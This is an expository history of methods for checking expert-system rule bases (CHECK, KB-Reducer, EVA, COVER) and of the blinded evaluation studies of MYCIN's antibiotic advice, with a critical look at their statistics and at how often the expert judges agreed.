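Suwa and colleagues' program examined each table separately, so it did not check whether one rule's conclusion was of use to another rule. A group at the aerospace company Lockheed addressed this question with a program called CHECK. They wrote it for the Lockheed Expert System (LES), a general framework that others could fill with rules for a particular subject. Perkins and Laffey (1984) report in *LES* that the first application of the system guided less-experienced maintenance staff in finding faults in a large signal-switching network.

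Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1985), in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness*, kept the four anomalies from Stanford, although they interpreted missing rules differently, and added three:

- **Circular rules** form a loop in which each rule depends on the next. In van Soest's example, grey skin implies a very long nose, a very long nose implies an elephant, and an elephant implies grey skin.
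- **A dead-end clause** is a condition that the program can never settle, because it cannot ask the user about it and no rule draws a conclusion about it.
- **An unreachable clause** is a conclusion that serves no purpose, because it is not one of the program's goals and no other rule has it as a condition.

These definitions of dead-end and unreachable clauses suit an engine that chains backward from a goal. Van Soest notes that the two terms should be swapped for an engine that chains forward from the data.

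A typing mistake can easily make a conclusion unreachable. Preece and colleagues give a rule that concludes that a tenured teacher is a "PROFESOR", a word no other rule mentions. If other rules test whether somebody is a professor, and no other rule can establish this, their conditions become dead ends. The ONCOCIN checker might miss the mistake, because the rule looks correct when compared with others that conclude about the same misspelled word.

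To find these faults, CHECK compares every rule with every other and stores the results in three tables. One compares the rules' IF parts, another compares their THEN parts, and the last records whether the THEN part of one rule supplies a condition for another. Preece and colleagues show how this works with six rules about a university, four of which are:

- Rule 1: a university member who is enrolled is a student.
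- Rule 2: a student without a bachelor's degree is an undergraduate.
- Rule 3: a student is an undergraduate.
- Rule 4: a student with a bachelor's degree is a graduate student.

Rules 2 and 3 have the same conclusion, and the conditions of Rule 2 include those of Rule 3, so Rule 3 subsumes Rule 2. Rules 3 and 4 have conflicting conclusions, and the conditions of Rule 4 include those of Rule 3, so a student with a degree would be both an undergraduate and a graduate student. Deleting Rule 3 would remove both anomalies. CHECK reports the two pairs, but a person has to notice that both include Rule 3.

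Rule 1 uses enrolment to establish that somebody is a student, and Rule 6 infers enrolment from being a student, so the two rules form a loop. CHECK finds loops by following the links in its third table from rule to rule until it runs out of links or returns to a rule it has already visited.

A loop may be harmless too. The engine van Soest worked with used each rule only once, so it could not loop forever, and MYCIN skipped any rule that would make it reason in a circle. Preece and colleagues add that a pair of rules like these is useful only if the user can break the loop by supplying one of the facts directly. For example, Rule 1 works if the program can ask the user whether somebody is enrolled.

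CHECK also produced a chart of the dependencies among the rules and between the rules and the program's goals. A builder who wants to change a rule can use the chart to see which other rules rely on its conclusion. Van Soest observed that deleting a rule carries different risks from adding one. A deletion cannot create a conflict or a loop, but it can turn another rule's condition into a dead end.

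CHECK tested for gaps less thoroughly than the Stanford program. According to Preece and colleagues, what the Lockheed group first called a missing rule was really a missing value. If an object's size can be small, medium or large, and the rules mention only small and large, CHECK reports that no rule uses "medium". This takes little computation because the program looks at each value once, without building combinations of values, but it misses many gaps. Suppose one rule covers children with low blood counts and another covers adults with normal counts. Every value appears in some rule, so CHECK reports nothing, even though no rule covers a child with normal counts.

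In their second article, *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) renamed this check "unreferenced attribute values". They also added a search for unnecessary IF conditions, which arise, for example, when two rules reach the same conclusion and differ only in requiring opposite answers to one question. Another new check looked for conditions that require an illegal value, meaning one the parameter cannot have. Apart from its search for loops, CHECK still compared rules only in pairs, so it could miss errors that arise only when several rules are combined.

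### What the teams reported

Suwa and colleagues ran their checker periodically while they were building ONCOCIN's rule base. It suggested missing rules that the oncologist had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules, which generally arose because somebody had given a rule the wrong context and so put it in the wrong table. The doses in both rules might then be correct, and the repair was to move one rule to the correct treatment.

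In one false alarm, the checker proposed a rule for a combination of values that made no sense. When the builders and the specialists discussed why, they realized that several parameters they had recorded as separate yes/no questions were really alternative values of a single parameter. Recording them that way removes the impossible combinations, because a parameter in ONCOCIN can have only one value at a time. It also shrinks the table, for example from 16 combinations for four yes/no questions to 4 for one question with four possible answers.

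The programmers and oncologists found the tables much easier to read than a list of separate rules, and the tables made the rule base easier to modify. The tables had these benefits whether or not the checker found any errors.

Nguyen and colleagues make broader claims with less detail. They state that CHECK can help find many programming errors before testing begins, as well as gaps that both the programmer and the expert have overlooked, and that people had used it to analyse a wide variety of rule bases. Preece and colleagues object that the articles on CHECK contain no examples of its use on a real rule base. Van Soest's first experimental program located missing, unreachable and dead-end rules in several rule bases, but the paper does not describe them.

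Suwa and colleagues' account is the most convincing of the three because it connects the anomalies to particular mistakes and repairs. However, they wrote the program themselves and give no figures, so readers cannot tell how many rules the checker flagged, how many of those were false alarms, or how many errors remained when it found no more anomalies.

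## Checking chains of rules and keeping large rule bases correct

Two chains of rules can start from the same facts about a patient and lead to opposite advice, even if no two of the rules look inconsistent when compared directly. CHECK compared rules only in pairs, so it could miss such a contradiction.

### Six rules that pass every comparison in pairs

Suppose a clinic uses these invented rules, which are not sound medical advice, to decide whether to admit a patient to hospital:

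1. IF the patient has had an organ transplant, THEN the patient's defences are weak.
2. IF the patient's defences are weak, THEN admit the patient.
3. IF the patient has had an organ transplant and has a normal temperature, THEN the visit is routine.
4. IF the visit is routine, THEN do not admit the patient.
5. IF the patient has had an organ transplant and has a fever, THEN admit the patient.
6. IF a nurse can call on the patient at home, THEN do not admit the patient.

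Rules 2 and 4 give opposite advice, but one depends on weak defences and the other on a routine visit, so a program that compares their IF parts finds no overlap. Rules 2 and 5 give the same advice but from different conditions, so neither appears to subsume the other. Yet for a transplant patient with a normal temperature, Rules 1 and 2 together lead to admission, while Rules 3 and 4 together lead to the opposite.

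A table like the ONCOCIN checker's would have a row for patients with weak defences on a routine visit, and would mark Rules 2 and 4 as conflicting there. It would not show whether any patient could be in that row. Someone would have to trace the rules back to find out.

### Reducing each conclusion to its inputs

Allen Ginsberg of AT&T Bell Laboratories wrote a program, KB-Reducer, that does this tracing. For each conclusion in the rule base, it computes all the minimal sets of inputs that lead to that conclusion. A set is minimal if the conclusion no longer follows when any input is removed. Ginsberg called each set an environment and the full list the conclusion's label. Preece describes the procedure in detail in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*.

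KB-Reducer first sorts the rules into levels. Rules 1, 3, 5 and 6 use only facts that the user enters, so they are at level 0. Rules 2 and 4 depend on conclusions from level 0, so they are at level 1. The program then works upward:

- Rule 1 puts {transplant} in the label for weak defences.
- Rule 3 puts {transplant, normal temperature} in the label for a routine visit.
- Rule 5 puts {transplant, fever} in the label for admission, and Rule 6 puts {home nurse} in the label for no admission.
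- Rule 2 needs weak defences, so it adds {transplant} to the label for admission. The set {transplant, fever} is no longer minimal, and the program drops it.
- Rule 4 needs a routine visit, so it adds {transplant, normal temperature} to the label for no admission.

| Conclusion | Finished label |
|---|---|
| Weak defences | {transplant} |
| Routine visit | {transplant, normal temperature} |
| Admit | {transplant} |
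| Do not admit | {home nurse}; {transplant, normal temperature} |

KB-Reducer compares the labels of conclusions that cannot both hold. It does this while building the labels, but the comparison is easier to follow on the finished table. Since {transplant} is contained in {transplant, normal temperature}, every patient who meets the second description also meets the first. The program reports this as a contradiction. Neither {transplant} nor {home nurse} contains the other, but a transplant patient may well have a home nurse, so the program reports a potential contradiction. It would drop this report if the builder declared that the two facts could not occur together.

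The labels also expose redundant rules. KB-Reducer reports Rule 5 as redundant because it contributed only the environment that the program dropped. The builder should hesitate before deleting it, because a specialist might say that Rule 5 expresses the right policy and that Rule 2 is faulty, since it admits every transplant patient. If so, deleting Rule 5 would remove the better rule and keep the definite contradiction, while deleting Rule 2 would remove the contradiction and Rule 5 would no longer be redundant.

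Marie-Christine Rousset's program COVADIS also looked for contradictions that arise over chains of rules. Preece and Shinghal's *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* cites both COVADIS and KB-Reducer as examples of a general procedure that traces the possible chains from inputs to conclusions and then searches the results for anomalies.

### What the computation costs

Labels can grow quickly when a rule has several intermediate conditions. If a rule has three conditions, each with ten environments in its label, the program may have to form 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations before it discards those that are not minimal. In the worst case, each input can appear in an environment as true, appear as false, or be absent, so *n* inputs allow 3<sup>*n*</sup> environments, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs.

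Ginsberg (1988), in *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, accepted that any method offering a guarantee of this kind must be impractical in the worst case, but reported that KB-Reducer was feasible on fairly complex real rule bases. It took ten hours to check a rule base of 570 rules and generated 35,000 environments. He was optimistic because the worst case requires somebody to write rules that distinguish every combination of inputs. For 25 inputs, such a rule base would be larger than any that people had written by hand.

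Later experience at Boeing partly supported his view. Boeing extended the program to handle rules containing equations and ran it on seven of its own systems. The program found a variety of faults, and none of the systems came near the worst case. The developers still found that it needed a great deal of computation. AT&T, where Ginsberg had written it, never used it operationally.

KB-Reducer's reports are strictly valid only for an inference engine that has all the inputs at the start, uses every rule whose conditions hold, and never withdraws a conclusion. ONCOCIN's engine stopped at the first rule that succeeded, so KB-Reducer could report a contradiction between a normal rule and a default rule that would never both run. The test for redundant rules in Ginsberg's first version of the checker was also faulty, because its results depended on the order of the rules. He later published a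 corrected version.

### EVA and COVER

After CHECK, Lockheed ran a much larger project, the Expert Systems Validation Associate (EVA), from 1986 to 1993. Its builders wanted one set of tools that could check any expert system in any language. They translated each rule base into a common logical notation and used a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, to look for anomalies.

To test whether a rule is redundant, EVA removes it, assumes its conditions, and tries to prove its conclusion from the remaining rules. If EVA removes Rule 5 from the clinic's rules and assumes a transplant and a fever, Rules 1 and 2 still lead to admission, so Rule 5 is redundant. To find contradictions, EVA works backward from each pair of incompatible conclusions and collects the inputs that would produce both. KB-Reducer finds all the contradictions in one pass through the rules, while EVA checks each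 possible one separately.

EVA could also use facts that the builder declared about the subject. Without them, it could detect that a system might conclude both "male" and "not male". If the builder declared that male and pregnant were incompatible, it could detect that conflict too. Another of its tools checked for problems with certainty factors, such as a system concluding that a risk is high with 80% certainty and low with 90% certainty.

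EVA's translation captured only the logical content of the rules and lost features of the original languages that affected the order in which rules ran. Its search for gaps covered little beyond missing values. Lockheed eventually stopped developing EVA, and by the time Preece wrote his survey nobody was using it. One of the main reasons was that its builders had written it in Prolog, a logic programming language, and it was hard to move to other computers.

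Alun Preece wrote the first version of COVER in Britain and continued the work with Rajjan Shinghal at Concordia University in Montreal, with funding from Bell Canada. COVER runs the checks that need the least computation first. It starts with an integrity check, which finds faults such as a condition that nothing can satisfy, then compares rules in pairs, and finally traces chains. This order saves computation and makes the reports easier to read. If somebody has entered the same rule twice, every chain that passes through it will look redundant, and a builder who starts with the chains may have to read many reports of a single mistake.

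To find gaps without listing every combination of inputs, COVER considers only inputs that existing rules already connect, and it tries small combinations before large ones. If it finds that no rule covers patients with low blood counts, it does not also report every age group with low blood counts. Because it relies on existing connections, COVER may not report a missing rule that depends on two facts the specialist never related in any rule.

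*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* raises another objection to searching for gaps. Experts tend to speculate when asked about cases outside their experience, so a builder who fills every gap with their answers could add rules that are worse than no rule.

### What the checkers found in real systems

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five systems that their builders had already tested and delivered to users. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* gives the number of anomalies for four of them. System size is measured by the number of rules and similar components.

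| System | Purpose | Size | Redundancy | Conflict | Loops | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR (NASA) | Finding faults in a manoeuvring unit for astronauts | 170 | 10 | none | none | none |
| TAPES (3M) | Recommending adhesive tapes | 230 | 5 | 4 | none | 16 |
| DISPLAN (UK health service) | Planning patients' care | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 (Bell Canada) | Diagnosing and repairing faults | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | none | none |

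The table counts anomalies, some of which were harmless. Preece and Shinghal found that anomalies frequently coincided with errors. The exceptions were subsumed pairs and loops that the builders had intended, and gaps for situations in which the system was meant to do nothing. The counts may also be incomplete, since the table lists no gaps for DMS1 but Preece and Shinghal describe one. DMS1 had no rule for a user who had replaced a fuse that had not blown, and it did not need one.

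Other anomalies were plain mistakes. One rule in the NASA system was supposed to diagnose a fault when the unit's automatic control failed to correct a roll. Its conditions required this control to be off while a gyroscope was on. That combination could not occur, so the rule could never succeed. It should have required the control to be on.

DISPLAN contained a contradiction much like the one in the clinic's rules. One rule concluded that a homeless patient would not be going home. Another concluded that every category in the home assessment, including "going home", was irrelevant for a homeless patient. The system could therefore give "going home" the values "no" and "irrelevant" at once, though that category allowed only one value. A person reading the two rules could easily miss the clash because the second never mentions "going home" by name.

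The fastest checks proved the most useful. Integrity anomalies were numerous and very likely to be errors, and the time needed to find them grew only in proportion to the number of rules. The time needed to trace chains depended on how many conditions the rules had and how long the chains were, and had no clear relation to the size of the system. The chains in these systems were short. Preece and Shinghal suspected that this was common, which would make chain checks practical for most systems but also leave fewer errors for them to find.

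### Planting errors to test the checkers

To measure how many errors a checker misses, as well as how many it finds, researchers planted known faults in a rule base and counted how many the checker detected. Preece reviews these studies in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota planted faults in a 41-rule system about chip manufacturing. A simple checker found 38% of the faults introduced in the specification, 27% of those introduced in the design and 19% of those introduced in the code. Test cases chosen from the system's intended functions found 75%, 92% and 62%, respectively. The comparison overstates the advantage of testing, because the system was small enough to test exhaustively and the checker compared rules only in pairs.

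The contractor SAIC ran an experiment on two systems for the nuclear power industry. Groups of developers and specialists looked for planted faults, either by reading the rules or with the help of a checker. The groups with a checker found almost twice as many faults in 18% less time, with half as many false reports. Groups using VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, found 59% of the faults, while those using a simulated, more advanced checker found 69%. The result mattered for ordinary practice because, according to a survey Preece cites, reading the rules was the method that developers of business systems used most.

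Preece, Talbot and Vignollet (1997), in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, tested three tools on a 207-rule system for diagnosing aerospace faults. They made three faulty versions of it. A checker for conflicts and redundancy found at least 35% of the faults in each version. A checker for gaps found at least 27%, as did a program that generated test cases. Together the tools found at least 61%, and fewer than 29% of the faults they detected were found by more than one tool.

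This is the best evidence that builders should combine methods, although three faulty versions of one system are too few for firm statistics. Up to 39% of the planted faults escaped all three tools. The figures also depend on which faults the researchers considered plausible, and real ones may differ. Preece wanted studies to use errors from real projects, but noted that these were hard to find out about because developers did not like to publicize their failures.

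### XCON and the problem of upkeep

Changing a rule base that has passed every check can introduce new errors. The knowledge XCON needed to configure VAX computers for Digital changed whenever the company changed its products. XCON's builders planned its early evaluation informally, and according to Preece the test cases covered too little of the task to reveal flaws that would make the system fail in use.

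The usual safeguard during maintenance is regression testing, rerunning a stored set of cases after every change and looking for answers that have changed unexpectedly. A stored case with a Gram-positive organism in the blood could have exposed the weakness in Rule 383, which Davis added to MYCIN with TEIRESIAS. But regression testing covers only the situations that the stored cases represent, so a set with the shortcomings of XCON's early test cases would miss the same kinds of error after every revision. For a system like XCON, the correct answers also change, so somebody must revise the stored ones when a part goes out of production.

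Covering the possibilities takes many test cases, and past cases are often scarce. By one rough estimate, MYCIN's rules contained about 900 separate paths, and real consultations followed several at once. A single test case for ONCOCIN might need values for 20 parameters over 10 visits, so its builders wrote ScriptGen, a program that used knowledge of the treatment protocols to generate plausible patient histories and record what each one tested. When researchers planted ten errors in ONCOCIN's rules, ScriptGen's cases revealed five. Redundant rules could keep the tests from revealing an error, so it made sense to run an anomaly checker first.

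Checkers also helped with maintenance. DISPLAN had three rules about patients' mental state, and two of them made the third redundant. The builders had introduced the idea that an assessment could be irrelevant but had not updated all the older rules to match. The redundancy did no immediate harm, but it was a sign that the revision was incomplete.

Ginsberg hoped KB-Reducer would eventually let users at sites across a nationwide network change their local rules safely. In principle, the program only has to recompute the labels that a change affects. Boeing's developers were still asking for this kind of incremental checking, which suggests that rechecking the whole rule base after each change remained a practical obstacle.

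### Procedures for industry and government

Builders usually cannot specify an expert system's right advice for every case, but John Rushby argued in an influential report for NASA that they could still specify a good deal. Input formats, speed and the behaviour of the user interface are no harder to specify than in other software. For the advice itself, he separated minimum requirements from desired ones. In Preece's example, a program that plans how to load vehicles must never produce a load so unbalanced that it endangers the operators. It should also come within 15% of the best arrangement in at least 90% of cases, though the best arrangement may be hard to define. A builder can try to prove that the program meets the first requirement even if the second remains a matter of judgment.

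Rushby and Crow (1990) examined the NASA fault-finding system that COVER also checked. They used a simple checker and test cases, and found errors and shortcomings. These errors were already in the system, which makes them more realistic than planted ones, but there is no way of knowing how many the methods missed.

Lance Miller proposed that testers look for faults in order of the damage they could do. Basic safety comes first. In interviews, specialists identify dangerous actions, such as opening a spacecraft's airlock when the system has not established that everyone inside is wearing a spacesuit. Testers then check essential functions, the handling of bad input, and finally secondary functions such as help and explanation. A complex system will always contain some errors, and the order is meant to make the remaining ones harmless. Faults in explanation therefore rank low, although a physician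 who relies on explanations to catch bad advice might rank them higher.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, funded SAIC to work out how the nuclear industry could check expert systems. As part of this work, SAIC assessed how well 134 techniques from conventional software carried over to these systems and ran its experiment with planted faults. The project had the advantage of testing the recommended kind of tool on systems from the nuclear industry.

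Some researchers went further and tried to prove that a system could never enter a forbidden state, whatever order its rules ran in. This suited languages such as OPS5, where rules act on a shared memory and their order matters, so checkers that ignore order work poorly. Most published proofs were for toy problems, such as playing tic-tac-toe or packing supermarket bags, and even these took a lot of effort. IBM had more success on an industrial-scale system by adapting its "Cleanroom" software development method.

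Despite these efforts, Preece, Talbot and Vignollet wrote in 1997 that none of the verification tools was widely used, partly because there was so little quantitative evidence that they worked.

### A rule base can pass every check and be wrong

Consider two rules for tetracycline, the antibiotic that discolours young children's teeth:

IF the patient is under 8, THEN tetracycline is acceptable.
IF the patient is 8 or over, THEN tetracycline is not acceptable.

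The conclusions of these rules have been swapped. Every patient still falls under exactly one rule, so there is no conflict, gap, redundancy or loop. KB-Reducer would compute the labels {under 8} and {8 or over}, which no patient can satisfy together, and report no errors. The system would then approve the drug only for the patients the real rule was written to protect.

EVA could detect the mistake if a builder had declared that being under 8 is incompatible with tetracycline. Whoever writes the declaration must already know the medicine, and O'Keefe and O'Leary point out that such knowledge also needs checking, takes effort to collect, and may change. The declaration may also be too strict, since a system that rightly broke the tetracycline rule in a life-threatening case would violate it.

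Declarations work best for things a system must never do. A list of forbidden combinations could not show that MYCIN chose well among several reasonable drugs.

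## Comparing advice with specialists: the three MYCIN studies

MYCIN's builders needed specialists to judge whether it chose well among several reasonable drugs. By 1973 they had run perhaps a hundred cases of bacteremia through the program, revising the rules to fix the problems they found. Cohen and Axline, the physicians whose knowledge the rules recorded, were increasingly impressed by its recommendations and encouraged a formal experiment. According to *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the project's history, the group worried that praise from its own members would not be enough, since critics had faulted many earlier projects for relying on anecdotes. The group went on to run three studies.

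### The gold standard

To score a program, evaluators need a gold standard, an answer that people in the field accept as correct. Medicine often has one. Researchers developing a blood test for liver disease can compare its results with those of biopsies, in which a small piece of the liver is removed and examined. If the blood test predicts the biopsy results well, some patients can avoid a biopsy.

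Neither the organism that the laboratory eventually grew nor the patient's recovery was a reliable standard for judging MYCIN's advice. Suppose MYCIN recommended drugs that covered four likely bacteria, and the laboratory then found a fifth, so rare that no specialist on the case expected it. The advice was still sensible given what anyone knew when the patient needed treatment. Recovery was unreliable because some patients with serious infections die despite the best available treatment, and others improve on the wrong drug.

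The group therefore compared MYCIN with specialists who had the same information. They counted its advice as correct if the specialists agreed with it, "even if both MYCIN and the experts turned out to be wrong". This was probably the best standard they had, but it measures agreement with the profession, so a program that copies a bad habit shared by specialists scores well.

Disagreement among specialists also limits the score that anyone can reach. Suppose two drugs are both defensible for a patient, but half the judges accept only the first and half accept only the second. Even the best prescriber could then get approval from only half the judges, so 50% would be the highest possible score. When the group began, it did not know how much specialists disagreed about treating serious infections.

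### Study 1: five judges from Stanford

Shortliffe designed the first study and reported it in his 1974 dissertation. Five faculty members and fellows (physicians in advanced training) from Stanford's Division of Infectious Diseases judged MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteremia. Each evaluator ran the first case himself to get a feel for the program, then read printed transcripts of the other 14. In answer to questions inserted in the transcripts, the evaluators judged whether MYCIN was right that the patient needed treatment, and whether it was right about which organisms were significant, what they were, and which drugs would cover them. They also rated the consultation as a whole.

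The judges approved of just under 75% of MYCIN's performance. The researchers found this encouraging but rather low for an expert program. They did not know how high a rating was achievable, because the same judges had not rated any human prescribers.

The evaluators complained that they could not get a feel for a patient from a list of MYCIN's questions and answers, and wondered how the program could. They knew they were judging a computer, and there was evidence that they held it to different and perhaps stricter criteria than a human consultant. All five worked at Stanford, where the program had been developed. Prescribing habits and the drug resistance of bacteria vary by region, so critics wanted to know how MYCIN would perform elsewhere. Some evaluators also balked at the time it took to consider 15 cases thoroughly.

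### Study 2: judges from elsewhere

For the second study, in the mid-1970s, the group recruited ten evaluators, five from Stanford and five from other centres. To answer the complaint about transcripts, the group instead gave each evaluator copies of the charts of 15 patients with bacteremia, up to the point at which a physician had to choose treatment. The group also offered a small payment and designed the forms around checklists, but some evaluators still took more than a year to return them.

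The evaluators again knew that the advice came from a computer, and some of their comments were as much about computers as about the advice. One evaluator, who was working from a chart and had not seen the patient, objected that the program could not adequately judge how sick the patient was, and that a person would have to see such a patient to do so.

Overall approval was again about 75%, which discouraged the group because they had refined the bacteremia rules considerably since Study 1. The abstract of the published report gives a higher figure, 90.9%, but that covers only the Stanford experts' approval of MYCIN's choice of therapy. The 75% comes from the whole panel, and *The Problem of Evaluation* describes it at one point as the share of cases in which a majority of the experts approved.

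The method of counting can greatly change the percentage. If six of ten evaluators approve of the advice in every case, a majority approves in 100% of cases, but only 60% of the individual ratings are favorable. Anyone comparing MYCIN's percentages therefore has to check who judged, what they judged, and whether the researchers counted cases or ratings.

After two studies, the group wondered whether 75% might be an upper limit, given how much specialists disagreed. To find out, they needed the same judges to rate human prescriptions as well, without knowing which ones were human.

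### Study 3: a blinded comparison

The third study looked at the choice of drugs for meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain and spinal cord, before the laboratory has identified the organism. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes how the study was run. Victor Yu had written meningitis rules for MYCIN, and most of his co-authors had also worked on the program, so the design had to keep their hopes from influencing the result.

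A physician who knew neither MYCIN's methods nor its meningitis rules chose ten patients from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford, looking for difficult cases of different kinds. The set had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with at most three viral cases. At least one bacterial case had to have a positive Gram stain of the spinal fluid and at least one a negative stain. A detailed summary of each case gave the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and hospital course before treatment. The researchers ran MYCIN from these summaries alone and did not modify the program for the test.

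Eight people at Stanford with no connection to MYCIN prescribed treatment from the same summaries. They were five faculty members and a senior fellow in infectious diseases, a senior resident and a senior medical student. The resident and the student had just finished six weeks of training in infectious diseases. All eight could consult any reference book and take as long as they liked. The researchers added MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, which made ten prescriptions for each patient and 100 in all.

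Eight specialists at other institutions, all of whom had published clinical reports on managing meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. For each patient, each evaluator read the summary, wrote a recommendation, and marked each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a standard format. The evaluators did not know who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program. This blinding prevented evaluators from marking MYCIN up or down for being a machine. The shorter forms helped the researchers complete the evaluation in less than half the time Study 2 had taken.

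The human prescribers ranged from a medical student to faculty, which provided a check on the test's difficulty. *Case Study*, a set of University of St Andrews teaching slides on the experiment, points out that the student's poor result shows the problems were not easy. If the student had scored as well as the faculty, a high score for MYCIN would have meant little.

The table below gives the results. A rating counts as acceptable if the evaluator marked the prescription as equivalent or as an acceptable alternative. A majority means at least five of the eight evaluators.

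| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases with majority approval, of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
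| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

Evaluators rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable more often than any other prescriber's. The five faculty members averaged 55.5% acceptable ratings. A majority of evaluators approved MYCIN's prescriptions in seven cases, the same number as for the physicians who had treated the patients.

The last column uses a different standard, the organism that the hospital eventually identified. The two standards sometimes give different results. Faculty member 5 never missed a treatable organism but won only 42.5% of the ratings, while faculty member 1 missed one and won 62.5%. In the three cases MYCIN lost, it prescribed penicillin, which is listed in the table as effective against the organism, but at least half the evaluators wanted broader cover until the laboratory reported. For a case of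 meningococcal meningitis, four evaluators prescribed penicillin and the other four added a second drug, so MYCIN fell one vote short of a majority. For the other two cases, which turned out to be group B streptococcus and *Listeria*, most evaluators chose a two-drug combination.

The treating physicians avoided misses, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. Extra drugs can be stopped later, but until then they expose the patient to more side effects and to new infections by resistant organisms. Yu and colleagues describe MYCIN and the faculty as more selective.

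### How far the result supports the claim

Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN's choice of drugs for meningitis compared favourably with that of Stanford's specialists. They also wrote that the data "demonstrate the program's reliability". The experiment supports the comparison with specialists fairly well, but it gives little support to the claim about reliability.

MYCIN received 52 favorable ratings and the best faculty member received 50, so a single evaluator could have erased the lead by changing his mind about two prescriptions. Majority approval in seven of ten cases is no stronger as evidence. If the ten patients had been a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so specialists might usually reject the program's advice or almost always accept it.

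The paper's statistical test does not remove this uncertainty. It compares the differences between prescribers with the scatter in each prescriber's own scores, to check whether the ten prescribers' ratings might have differed only by chance. The researchers rejected this possibility (F = 3.29 with 9 and 70 degrees of freedom, p < 0.01). The degrees of freedom suggest that they treated the eight evaluators' scores for each prescriber as the repeated measurements. Ten prescribers give the 9, and eight scores for each prescriber give 10 × (8 − 1) = 70. Using the ten patients as the repeats would have given 10 × (10 − 1) = 90.

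The test therefore supports the claim that another panel of similar specialists would also have found some prescribers better than others on the same ten patients. It has no bearing on how MYCIN would do with a hospital's next patients, which would matter more to the hospital.

It also doesn't show which prescribers differed. Yu and colleagues describe a follow-up test for comparing them individually, but the paper as reprinted in the project's history includes no result from it. The published figures allow a rough reconstruction, if the eight evaluators were indeed the repeats. A difference between two prescribers had to be about 22 of the 80 ratings to be significant. MYCIN beat the student by 28, the resident by 16, and the lowest-rated faculty member by 18. By this estimate, MYCIN did reliably better than the medical student, but did not differ significantly from any of the physicians.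 MYCIN may have been as good as the specialists, or the study may have been too small to detect a real difference.

The comparison of missed organisms depends on even less evidence. The prescribers missed a treatable organism seven times in total, and five of these misses were in one patient, who had tuberculous meningitis. Only five prescribers missed anything, so each of them must have missed this case, and the student must account for the other two misses. Without that patient, the physicians in the study, like MYCIN, would have missed no organisms.

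The choice of cases probably affected the scores too. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult and varied patients, because ten consecutive admissions might have included few of the rarer forms of meningitis. They expected that the evaluators would have agreed more on routine cases. Difficult cases may also have suited MYCIN. The paper attributes its success partly to the fact that a rare disease stays in the program once somebody has entered it, and this would help more with a set that had to include tuberculous and fungal meningitis than with an ordinary week's admissions.

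The summaries may also have helped MYCIN. In the tuberculosis case, a subtle clue was that the patient had had a headache and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission. Somebody at the hospital had asked about this and recorded it, and the summary gave it to all the prescribers. The test measured how well the prescribers interpreted findings that other people had collected, not whether a hurried physician at a terminal would have given MYCIN the same facts. The Stanford physicians also could not examine the patient or ask another question, which they would normally have done.

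MYCIN's knowledge of meningitis came partly from hundreds of cases in the records of three hospitals. Yu and colleagues do not say whether the hospital that supplied the ten test patients was one of the three. If it was, some of those patients may have resembled cases that had shaped the rules. The group reported further tests on several hundred patients, but these were not blinded comparisons with specialists.

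Later accounts sometimes gave higher scores than the published ones. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that even infectious-disease faculty received at best a rating of 70 to 80% from other experts, and that 75% was better than Stanford's faculty could generally achieve. In the published table, the best faculty member received 62.5% and MYCIN received 65%. The University of St Andrews slides give MYCIN a score of 65 out of 80, which would be 81%, but 65 was the percentage and the score was 52.

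### How often the specialists agreed

In 1979 Reed Letsinger, then a graduate student in the group, reanalyzed the 800 ratings to find out how reliable they were. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports his analysis, which the group had not published before.

He looked first for evaluators who contradicted themselves. In 15 ratings, an evaluator rejected a prescription identical to his own recommendation. In another 22, an evaluator gave different marks to identical prescriptions for the same patient. These 37 ratings were 4.6% of the 800. The contradictions probably arose because the forms showed doses as well as drugs. The researchers had asked the evaluators to judge acceptability by the choice of drug alone, but some seem to have marked prescriptions down for the dose. The rate is low, but it averages nearly four ratings per prescriber, which is more than MYCIN's lead of two over the best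 faculty member.

Disagreement between evaluators was far more common. The eight evaluators were all published authorities on meningitis and read the same summaries. Letsinger called a prescription generally acceptable if six or more of them accepted it, and generally unacceptable if two or fewer did. Fifty-three of the 100 prescriptions fell in between. On average, two evaluators gave the same verdict on a prescription 59.1% of the time. The evaluators accepted 53.5% of all the prescriptions, and two people accepting that share at random would have agreed about half the time, so the evaluators' agreement was only modestly better than chance.

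Such disagreement makes it harder to tell good prescribers from bad ones. In the extreme case, where evaluators agree no more often than they disagree, every prescriber gets about half the votes. Letsinger therefore looked for a pattern that would let him remove some of the disagreement. It was spread fairly evenly across patients and prescribers, so he couldn't remove it by leaving out one or two of them. Differences in leniency between evaluators explained almost none of it, so adjusting their scores would have done little. He found slight signs of schools of thought, in which evaluators 1, 3 and 4 tended to agree with one another, as did 2 and 6. But evaluator 8 agreed with both groups, and the clusters were too weak to explain much of the disagreement.

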